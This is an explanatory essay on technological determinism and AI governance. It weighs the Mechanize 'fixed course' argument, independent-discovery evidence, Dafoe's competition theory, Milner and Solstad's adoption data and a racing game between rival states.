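# Whether dominant technological trends leave AI governance institutions with little influence

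## What does it mean for governance to have little influence over AI?

AI governance is the work of setting rules for the people who build and use artificial intelligence. Governments do this through laws, regulators and treaties, companies by binding themselves to safety policies, and other bodies by writing technical standards or testing new models. Researchers disagree about whether governance has much effect on AI. Some think AI's course depends on a few strong forces, mainly the growth of computing power and the competition to use it, and that rules matter little by comparison. Others point out that institutions have slowed or redirected technologies before, sometimes when a lot of money was at stake.

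In this debate, a governance institution is a body or standing set of rules that constrains AI developers or users. Examples include regulators, laws, treaties, testing institutes, standards, and company policies that really bind the company. A policy lever is an action the institution can take to change an outcome, such as refusing an export licence, imposing an audit duty or paying a subsidy. A driver is a cause that accounts for much of the change in a technology over time.

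An institution's influence is best understood as counterfactual, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the institution had not acted. How active an institution is tells us little about its influence. If a regulator publishes hundreds of pages of rules that require only what every company already does, it has no influence. A treaty that nobody has ever had to enforce may have had a lot of influence if it led a government to drop a weapons programme.

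A claim about an institution's influence rests on a comparison, because nobody can observe the same world without the institution. The economist Robert Heilbroner gives a small example in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). Manufacturers introduced the system of interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England, but it took root in neither country, for lack of government interest or market demand. He attributes its success in America mainly to government support and to a society with high labour costs and no guild traditions. Government support therefore seems to have mattered, but because America also differed in its wages and guilds, the comparison can't show how much of the success was due to government.

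### Five outcomes an institution might change

It also matters what the influence is over. Take AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and suppose a company wants to build agents able to do entire jobs. An institution could affect five different outcomes:

- Whether the technology arrives. If a worldwide ban held, nobody would ever build such agents.
- When it arrives. A slow licensing process might push them back three years.
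- In what form. A regulator could require every agent to keep a record of its actions and to stop on command.
- Under whose control. Export rules might leave the agents with two American companies, or a public programme might put them in the hands of many governments.
- How people use it. A law could keep agents out of criminal sentencing and leave them free to do accounts.

A good deal of the disagreement comes from confusing influence over whether a technology arrives with influence over when it arrives and how it is used. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, but allow that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. Their claim is therefore compatible with the view that regulation has changed how hospitals use AI.

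Timing shades into arrival, too. In year thirty, nobody can tell a permanent ban from a forty-year delay.

Some people decide whether to build a technology, and others then decide whether to adopt it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a working steam device in antiquity, but it remained a toy.

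For AI, the most commonly cited driver is compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers to fit a mass of data, and running the system means using it for a task. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute scaling means improving AI systems by training or running them with ever more compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough compute to train a model of that level existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is a short gap, though this is one model and a rough inference from sales. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the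 Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), suspects that AI tools are changing so quickly, amid so many unproven claims about them, that protective strategies may be impossible to devise.

### From the steam-mill to AI

Technological determinism, which is much older than AI, is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. These are two separate claims, and many people hold only one of them. Karl Marx expressed the second when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist.

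Heilbroner considered the two separately. He thought technology follows a fixed sequence because inventors often arrive at the same invention at the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead, and scientists can predict in broad terms what it will be able to do decades later. He suggested that the sequence exists because a society can't build what it doesn't understand or what its industries can't make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, understood their steam engine well enough but still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Heilbroner said this didn't prove his view but justified looking further.

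He was more careful about society, and settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". Machines determine much about what sort of workers and supervisors an economy needs, but their designers have to account for local wages and schooling, so society also shapes the machines. He ended by calling determinism a problem of one historical period, in which technical change is unrestrained while the "agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". This claim is much weaker than it first appears, because better agencies might solve the problem. By the time Smith (1994) reprinted the essay in *Does Technology Drive History?*, the question was to what extent technology determines a society's forms, and by what means.

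The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), used the phrase "autonomous technology" as a label for every idea on which technology is out of human control. He rejected the strongest form of determinism, because climate, religion, markets and politics also change societies and nobody can isolate one factor as the main cause. He also rejected the view that people simply choose their technologies. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s they chose to adopt snowmobiles, which made herding faster, but they did not choose the consequences. The herds' fertility fell, possibly from the strain of mechanised roundups. The machines cost so much that many families had to sell their animals and give up herding, and a highly egalitarian community quickly became unequal.

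Winner calls this technological drift. Many lines of innovation lead to outcomes that nobody chose, and the people harmed often find out only after the damage is done, when it is too late to organise against it. Drift leaves institutions with little influence even though the outcome was not fixed in advance. Evidence that regulators failed to shape a technology therefore does not show that it would have followed the same course whatever they did.

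Sociologists objected more directly. Pinch and Bijker, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, treat technologies as social constructs. Social groups interpret the same device differently, which Pinch and Bijker call "interpretative flexibility", until one version becomes settled. Their standard case is the bicycle. As Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* retells it, a rival nineteenth-century design had a large front wheel, and the modern design became standard because people came to think of the bicycle as transport rather than sport, not because of an inner drive towards efficiency.

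Son also gives the determinists' reply. Jacques Ellul, the French thinker from whom Winner took the idea of autonomous technology, was writing about the technological system as a whole, so the history of one device doesn't refute him. But governments have to regulate individual technologies, and very little about any one of them follows from a claim about the whole system. The bicycle is also limited as evidence against determinism. It shows that a technology's form can vary with what people want from it, which Winner himself, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, thought a needed corrective to naive determinism. But riders drove the changes in that history, and no regulator appears in it. A technology can be malleable even when governance institutions have no influence over it.

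The social-shaping view has mostly prevailed among scholars but has barely reached public discussion of AI. Zachary's example is an October 2025 video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders, who treats AI as an outside force acting on society and then proposes ways to cope with it, including a 32-hour working week. Zachary thinks scholars are partly to blame. He quotes Winner's complaint, made about 25 years ago, that constructivist ideas are useful for reconstructing past choices but nearly useless for decisions still ahead.

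Jedlička also finds determinist thinking among AI-risk researchers. He examines scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people gradually lose control of the economy and the state to AI systems. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Someone who builds a forecast this way has assumed that institutions have little influence, so the forecast can't be evidence for that claim, whether or not the scenarios turn out right.

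### Five views of AI governance

The argument has split into five views about AI, which disagree as much about why governance might be weak as about whether it is.

On the fixed-course view, the same technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever institutions do, so policy can at most delay them. Barnett and colleagues hold this view. They work at Mechanize, a company trying to automate all jobs.

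On the competition view, institutions could in principle choose otherwise, but those that did would be at a disadvantage against their rivals. The physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed a version of this view in a passage that Winner quotes. He said that nations where science and technology flourished came to dominate, so other nations had to adopt science and technology too, even where their traditions favored a different path. On this view, a binding agreement among the rivals would make a large difference, whereas on the fixed-course view it would only delay the outcome.

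People who hold the steering view accept that a technology's arrival is hard to prevent, but think policy can still shape its form, safeguards and use. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, comes close to this view in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. He argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, which is called "differential" technology development. Heilbroner argued similarly in 1967 that the general level of technology may follow its own path, but that where a society applies it depends partly on what that society rewards.

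According to the lever view, a dominant driver of AI progress can increase institutions' influence if it depends on something that policy can control. Suppose progress depends on advanced chips that only a few factories can make. Those factories are a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. A government with authority over the factories would have more power over AI than if progress came from ideas developed by many people on their own laptops.

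On the last view, the political-choice view, governance is weak because of lobbying, ideology and the way people have designed institutions, not because of technology. Heilbroner blamed laissez-faire ideology for holding back political control of technology under early capitalism. On Son's reading, Winner thought people had let technology get out of control by ignoring its politics.

These views can overlap. Within about ten pages, Heilbroner held that technology develops in a fixed sequence, that society steers it, and that ideology had weakened society's control over it.

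### How much a driver explains and how far it can be moved

Even if a technological trend explains most of the change in an outcome, it doesn't follow that governance has little influence over that outcome. Policy may be able to change the trend or stop it from affecting the outcome. Much of the dispute comes from this gap in the argument.

A river without a dam might have fifty years of records in which rainfall upstream explains 90 per cent of the variation in its flow. Engineers then build a dam, and its operators hold water back in wet months and release it in dry ones. Rainfall stays the same, but the level downstream now depends mostly on how the operators use the gates. The 90 per cent figure was correct, but it could not show what a dam would do because the river had no dam during those fifty years.

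A little algebra makes the point general. Call the outcome Y, the driver X and the strictness of policy Z, and suppose that Y = aX + bZ, with X and Z varying independently. The share of the variation in Y that the driver explains is then

a²Var(X) / (a²Var(X) + b²Var(Z)),

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how much a quantity has moved around. If policy has barely changed over the period, Var(Z) is close to zero and the driver's share is close to 100 per cent, however large b may be. But b is exactly the number that anyone considering a stricter policy wants to know. A long record of light regulation can't supply it.

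Policy can also act on the driver itself. A government can tax chips or refuse to license their export. If a policy shifts the driver X by an amount d, the outcome shifts by a × d, so the stronger the driver, the more the outcome changes for each unit of change in X. This is the reasoning behind the lever view. If compute explains most of AI progress, then a policy that changes compute substantially will have a large effect, so that premise alone doesn't show that governance is hopeless. The conclusion may still be true if d is tiny, because the government lacks the will or buyers get round the rule, but that is a separate premise about politics and enforcement.

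None of this shows that anyone can stop AI. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay its arrival at the bottom. Most dams also only delay the water, but their operators decide when it is released, who draws on it and whether the town below floods. Similarly, institutions that could not prevent AI would still have more than a little influence if they could affect when it arrives, who can use it and whether it causes harm.

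Governance institutions can block a technological trend only if it depends on something they can control. AI progress may meet that condition if it depends on a few chip factories and a few very large training runs. The copying of finished models is harder to control, because once a model's files are on the open internet, anyone with enough storage can keep them, and there is no obvious point at which to intervene.

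## Does technology follow a fixed course whatever institutions decide?

The fullest recent case for a fixed course is the essay that Barnett and colleagues published in October 2025. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed it, and their argument has five steps:

1. Every invention needs earlier ones, which limits the order in which technologies can arrive. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
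2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, often in several places at once.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other end up with the same basic technologies.
4. People can hold back a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that gives its adopters a "quick, overwhelming" advantage they can't get any other way.
5. AI that fully replaces workers would give such an advantage, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a nation that refused it would soon fall behind.

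They conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

The claims about prerequisites, simultaneous invention and isolated societies describe how technology develops when nobody is trying to stop it. Only the claim about substitutes concerns what happens when an institution resists, so most of the argument against governance depends on it. The other claims still matter, because if they are false, there is no fixed course for institutions to resist.

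### What prerequisites settle

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. A contributor to Asterisk has built a "historical tech tree" of over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with more than 1,700 connections between them. For example, in 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of the Colt revolver to photograph Venus crossing the sun. His device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera.

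But prerequisites still allow technologies to arrive in many different orders. Suppose ten technologies all need electricity and none needs any of the others. Electricity has to come first, but the ten can then arrive in any of 3,628,800 orders. Drago likewise sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computer systems must come before tools for defending them. A government that funded the defensive tools first would be choosing one of the orders that the prerequisites allow.

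Prerequisites don't determine when a technology is invented either. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. The reinvention supports the fixed-course view, but the 35-year gap, a long time in the history of electronics, counts against it. The tree's maker also accepts that nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

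Barnett and colleagues measure the two-year gap before GPT-4 from when enough compute became available, but compute may have been the last prerequisite missing. Almost any gap looks short when measured from that point. A defender of the claim that inventions arrive once their prerequisites are in place could argue that the hourglass also lacked one, perhaps customers who wanted it. But counting demand as a prerequisite makes the claim nearly true by definition, and institutions can change demand.

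### What independent discovery shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. In 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a nearly identical design. Barnett and colleagues use all three cases, though the telephone case is less secure. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* mentions a Bell biographer who thinks Gray got the idea from rumours about Bell's plans.

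The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. In the same passage, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Part of his evidence was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all noticed the pattern over the previous century and a half. For technology, the legal scholar Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant inventions found that almost all were made by two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time.

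Lists of famous cases can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate, and most of the figures are low. In 1966, 1.2 per cent of nearly 2,000 surveyed academics said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. Judging by disputes over who invented something first, the rate for US patents is about 0.02 per cent.

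These rates suggest that when a researcher drops an idea, often nobody else discovers it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). This assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which may be wrong, and treats every idea alike, though most are minor. According to the review, independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big.

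AI is an idea of that kind, so Barnett and colleagues' argument is fairly strong here. If OpenAI had never existed, some other company would very probably have trained a model like GPT-4, though perhaps later. Drago points out that the present boom owes a lot to choices that weren't driven by profit, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the donations that founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Those choices may well have made the boom come sooner, but they don't show that it would never have come without them.

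But a policy that affects every inventor might prevent an invention that the loss of one inventor would not. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of making some invention within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Without one of the teams, it is still 96 per cent. Suppose a policy then cuts every team's chance to 3 per cent, perhaps by denying them all a material they need. The chance that at least one succeeds drops to 26 per cent. If the policy reaches only seven of the ten teams, the chance is 72 per cent.

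Lemley thinks simultaneous invention happens because inventors build on the same earlier work and respond to the same changes in demand or in the price of materials. A policy that changed these shared conditions might therefore affect every team at once. Barnett and colleagues could reply that no policy will reach every team, because some country or company will always refuse to go along. They may be right, but their claim is about rivalry, and evidence about Hall and Héroult can't support it.

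### Whether isolated societies converge

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that problems often have only one efficient solution. They compare these similarities with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which evolved separately into a very similar camera-like design.

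Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya didn't either, though they built raised and paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long and almost straight. Some historians say this was because they lacked suitable animals to pull carts. Drago isn't convinced, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also points out that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

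Even if the lack of animals does explain the missing carts, the example shows that the amount of convergence we find depends on how broadly we describe the technology. Both societies had ways of moving goods over land, but only one had wagons. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that "specifics varied with local circumstances", and most laws deal with specifics, such as what sort of vehicle may use the road, rather than whether a society will have transport at all.

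A determinist could answer that Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago anticipates this and objects that the spread of a technology from one society to another isn't independent invention, and that a prediction with no time limit can't be refuted. Both objections are right, although the spread of the wheel suggests that a society in contact with others finds it hard to do without a useful technology for long.

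More recent cases of isolation come from science. During the First World War, the share of citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the topics of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. New Things Under the Sun uses these cases as evidence that an idea can go undiscovered for decades even when people could have found it. The cases concern academic research, though, where commercial pressure to find the same answer is weaker than among companies selling AI.

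Other critics stress that single decisions have shaped much of history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had followed procedure, a nuclear war might have started. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain about the future. It is a weaker objection to the claim about sequence, because Barnett and colleagues could accept that a war might end technological progress and still hold that, without one, progress takes roughly the same path. The case also does not show that institutions have much influence, because Petrov avoided disaster by breaking his institution's rules.

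### The substitutes test

Governments have restricted nuclear power heavily, but Barnett and colleagues discount this example because people can burn gas instead. They point to nuclear weapons, which have no real substitute and which many countries built anyway. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

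Drago objects that the essay narrows its claim. It begins by claiming that all technologies arrive in roughly the same order, but by this point it covers only those with a decisive advantage. He also objects that nobody could refute the narrower claim, because if people give up a technology, a defender can say that its advantage must not have been decisive.

The second complaint goes a little too far. Before anybody knows whether a ban will hold, researchers can estimate how much worse the next-best option is and how soon an adopter would pull ahead of its rivals. Barnett and colleagues' explanation for cloning depends on how long its benefits would take to appear, which researchers could have estimated before any country banned it. The thesis could therefore be shown to be false, at least in principle. If a technology was far better than the next-best option and would quickly put adopters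 ahead of their rivals, but governments still kept it off the market for a century, that would count against the thesis.

But Barnett and colleagues chose their cases knowing how each one had turned out, and they never say how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming. Their examples therefore illustrate the thesis more than they test it, because a defender can explain away any successful ban by saying that the technology's advantage was not overwhelming.

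It also isn't obvious how AI scores. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it, whereas a thousand humanoid robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. Drago thinks tools that help workers could remain competitive for a long time, because they have more individual customers, and makers who sell to more people can learn faster and cut their costs, though he admits this is speculative. In the long run Barnett and colleagues seem to have the better argument, provided machines become as good as people at every task and cost less, because using a tool that needs a worker always includes the cost of the worker's time. Whether the advantage is "quick" depends on how soon that happens and in which jobs, and both are forecasts.

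How close a substitute is also depends on what the institution wants to forbid. There may be no close substitute for AI agents in general, but an agent that logs its actions and stops on command is a very close substitute for one that doesn't, since it does nearly the same work at perhaps a slightly higher cost. Barnett and colleagues' own test therefore implies that a rule requiring these features should be much easier to enforce than a ban on agents. So even if their argument is sound, it gives little reason to expect rules about the form of AI to fail. Institutions can also help create substitutes, as they did by subsidizing solar power.

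### What a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible but treat this as a minor point, because they think full automation will bring medical cures and great wealth, which would make waiting mainly harmful. However, a delay could be very valuable if people use the time well.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let B be the benefit that people lose by waiting one year, V the loss if AI causes a catastrophe, and r the amount by which a year of preparation lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

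rV > B.

Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Both figures are invented, and the delay may not lower the risk at all if nobody uses the extra year to prepare. The risk may even rise if careful developers wait while careless ones catch up.

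In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger who is more of a technodeterminist than most accepts much of the essay's determinism but still thinks the path matters. The blogger argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to keep paying for it. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the path. It does show that calling independence inevitable leaves out most of what mattered to the people living through it.

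Drago also takes the harm from delay seriously. Children will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and campaigns against self-driving cars could lead to deaths. But moving faster leaves society less time to adapt and plan. Drago quotes Barnett's earlier guess of roughly a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett and colleagues expect redistribution, investments and charity to support people in that case. Anyone who accepts both the guess and the remedy has a reason to want more time, because governments would have to put the laws and taxes for redistribution on that scale in place before wages collapsed.

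### Whether belief in inevitability makes itself true

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago regards the claim of inevitability as a recruiting tool. He argues that few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so Mechanize needs them to believe that refusing would change nothing. He also thinks a person who believed in inevitability wouldn't bother to work for it. That last point fails, because Barnett and colleagues say only that the outcome is fixed and openly hope to reach it sooner. But if one company's hiring can change the date, a government's decisions presumably can too.

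Fisher and Severini (2025) argue more generally in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming makes it more likely to arrive. By AGI they mean AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Companies and states that expect AGI want to be first, so they invest heavily and compete harder. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace the argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 named the desire for competitive advantage as one of the forces that would bring about superhuman intelligence.

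They also give reasons to distrust confident predictions of this kind. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal production that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Sceptics have also predicted badly. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who argued that growth usually levels off, fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent.

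Whether belief can make AGI inevitable depends on what a developer would do if it expected its rivals to hold back. Suppose a company loses 10 units if it waits while its rival builds, and loses 2 if it builds while its rival would have waited, perhaps because it takes on a risk for nothing. If p is the probability that the rival will build, the company should build when 10p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above one in six. Persuading both companies that the other will build could then start a race that neither wanted. But if the company would gain from building even while its rival waited, it would build whatever it believed, and talk of inevitability would make no difference. Fisher and Severini don't establish which situation AI companies are in. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the effect of belief on investment or policy.

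Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, look for the same sort of belief in public debate. They closely read three texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms. They find that all three texts present the future as largely settled unless people adopt the remedy each one proposes. They find similar assumptions in government policy, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to trigger regulation. In their view, the threshold assumes that more compute means more danger.

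By its own account, the study doesn't explain how such ideas reach policymakers, so the resemblance can't show that the texts influenced the policies. Officials might have chosen a compute threshold simply because compute is easy to count. The study also groups beliefs that could have opposite effects. Someone who thinks AI will take the same course whatever governments do has little reason to support regulation. MIRI, by contrast, thinks disaster is nearly certain unless governments act, and wants them to build a global "off switch" for AI development.

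## Does competition force states and companies to keep going?

The fixed-course argument relies heavily on rivalry between nations. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then an academic, proposed a theory of how this rivalry works. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build advanced AI. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he accepted the image of technology opening a door but added that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through".

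### How competition selects technologies

Dafoe thinks scholars have mostly used "technological determinism" to dismiss each other, and that the phrase covers several distinct claims. One is that people pursue political aims through design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is that a system gains momentum once people have sunk money into it, so a city that spread out around the car is hard to turn into one where people walk. A third is Winner's idea of drift. The most ambitious claim is about long-run trends. Transport has become faster and buildings taller over the centuries, and the number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead.

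If design has political effects, whoever writes the design rules has a good deal of influence, and if systems gain momentum, that influence is greatest before the big investments. Of these claims, only the one about long-run trends suggests that institutions can't do much.

Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on the scale they study. Those who reconstruct individual decisions usually find that people shaped the technology, while those who compare centuries usually find a pattern that nobody chose. He compares them to people studying water. Someone watching ripples explains them by wind and thrown stones, while someone measuring sea level around the world finds that it follows the Moon. Both are right about what they measured. Determinism is therefore more plausible for the whole world over centuries than for one country over ten years.

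Most AI policy concerns years or decades, though, and the theory does not predict when the larger pattern will take over. A thirty-year delay would last for most of a person's career, even though it would be too short to see on a graph of the last two thousand years.

Dafoe calls his explanation of the larger pattern military-economic adaptationism. Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others have to adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. In the end, most of the surviving societies use the technology, even if many of them disliked it. The theory leaves room for culture and individual preferences to decide the outcome wherever this pressure is weak.

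Wars are rare, so much of the competitive pressure has to come from governments imagining that they will be overtaken and acting before it happens. Dafoe acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to test, because a government that builds up its industry may be responding to a real threat or may simply believe in capitalism or national greatness.

### Japan before and after Perry

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years. Japan had firearms when the period began, but by his account the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to demand trade, showed what his cannons could do to the shore and said he would return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, which brought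 in a government determined to learn Western industry. Less than 90 years after Perry's visit, Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

Dafoe concludes that the Japanese did make a choice, but that it could last only until the West decided to force a different one on them. Even so, Japan held back a militarily important technology for about two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could do this because it was an island and hard to invade, and that a state on the Asian steppes would have had much less freedom.

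The history may also be more complicated than this. The historian Henry Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, calls the familiar story, in which Perry opened an isolated, despotic country that then modernised, "a mythology". Dafoe chose the case because it was unusually clean, so it illustrates his mechanism but can't show how often the mechanism operates. Japan also gave up guns alone, without any agreement with its future rivals, so its experience illustrates the danger of restraint by one country but is little evidence about restraint by several countries together.

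### What Dafoe thinks people can still shape

80,000 Hours' summary of the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* lists three things people have some ability to steer: how they develop a technology, who develops it and what they use it for first. Dafoe is more guarded. He supports differential development, which Drago also recommends, and his favorite example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. But he thinks differential development is hard to do deliberately. Someone has to find two feasible technological paths, which is already valuable information that companies are looking for, and then predict the consequences of each.

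Dafoe also warns that safety researchers may do work that companies would soon have done for commercial reasons. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Companies needed something like it anyway, because an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. Dafoe guesses that without any investment in safety, the method might have arrived two years later. He therefore recommends working on problems that companies would not otherwise solve in time, such as how to detect an AI system that hides its aims.

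In Dafoe's account, coordination matters most. A well-coordinated world could use AI only where it was safe, even if developers had only partly solved the problem of making it do what they intend. If they had solved it completely, rival governments could still use obedient AI systems against each other. Dafoe therefore thinks governance can still help, but he expects little from one country or company holding back and a lot from an agreement among rivals, which competition also makes difficult to reach.

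### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether countries adopt technology faster when they face more competition from abroad. They start from the premise that governments often block new technology because established industries lobby against it, and they cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. They argue that governments have more reason to overrule the lobbyists when they fear attack or coercion.

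They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each year they also measured how concentrated power was, using each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production and energy use. If sᵢ is the average share of state i and n is the number of states, the index is

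√[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The index of power concentration is 0 when all states are equally powerful and 1 when one state has all the power. Milner and Solstad treat low concentration as a sign of strong competition, and find that wars and military disputes were indeed more common when the index was low.

When the index was one standard deviation below its average, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year rather than 4.26 per cent. Over ten years, that is a rise of 72 per cent rather than 52 per cent. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which probably don't help much in a conflict, made the link about a fifth stronger. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but the reverse was not true.

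Milner and Solstad illustrate the mechanism with Sweden. For more than 25 years its parliament had rejected state funding for railways, and private attempts to build them had failed. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament soon approved large public investments. People had long known that railways could move troops, but defence now seemed urgent. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways. Competition gave the state a reason to act, and the state then largely decided when the railways arrived and where they ran.

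The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main analysis has over 82,000 observations, but concentration has only one value per year for the whole world, which gives fewer than 190 values, all from a single history. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption by year, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. Their whole model accounted for about 9 per cent in the data on individual countries and technologies. This fits Dafoe's claim that determinism looks truer at larger scales, but averaging also removes local noise and would make almost any worldwide influence look stronger.

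The study doesn't test whether rivals can agree to hold back. It covers the adoption of twenty technologies after their invention, and Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the rate at which people invented them. States made little effort to limit the spread of most of these technologies. Where states do want to limit a technology, Milner and Solstad expect concentrated power to make this easier, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. An agreement to hold back on AI may therefore be easier to reach with two leading powers than with ten, even if the two compete fiercely.

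### When racing pays

A simple game shows why rivals might race even if both would prefer not to. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their development of advanced AI or to race. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does: 4 rather than 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the purest form of the competition view, and it can arise without either country being reckless or mistaken.

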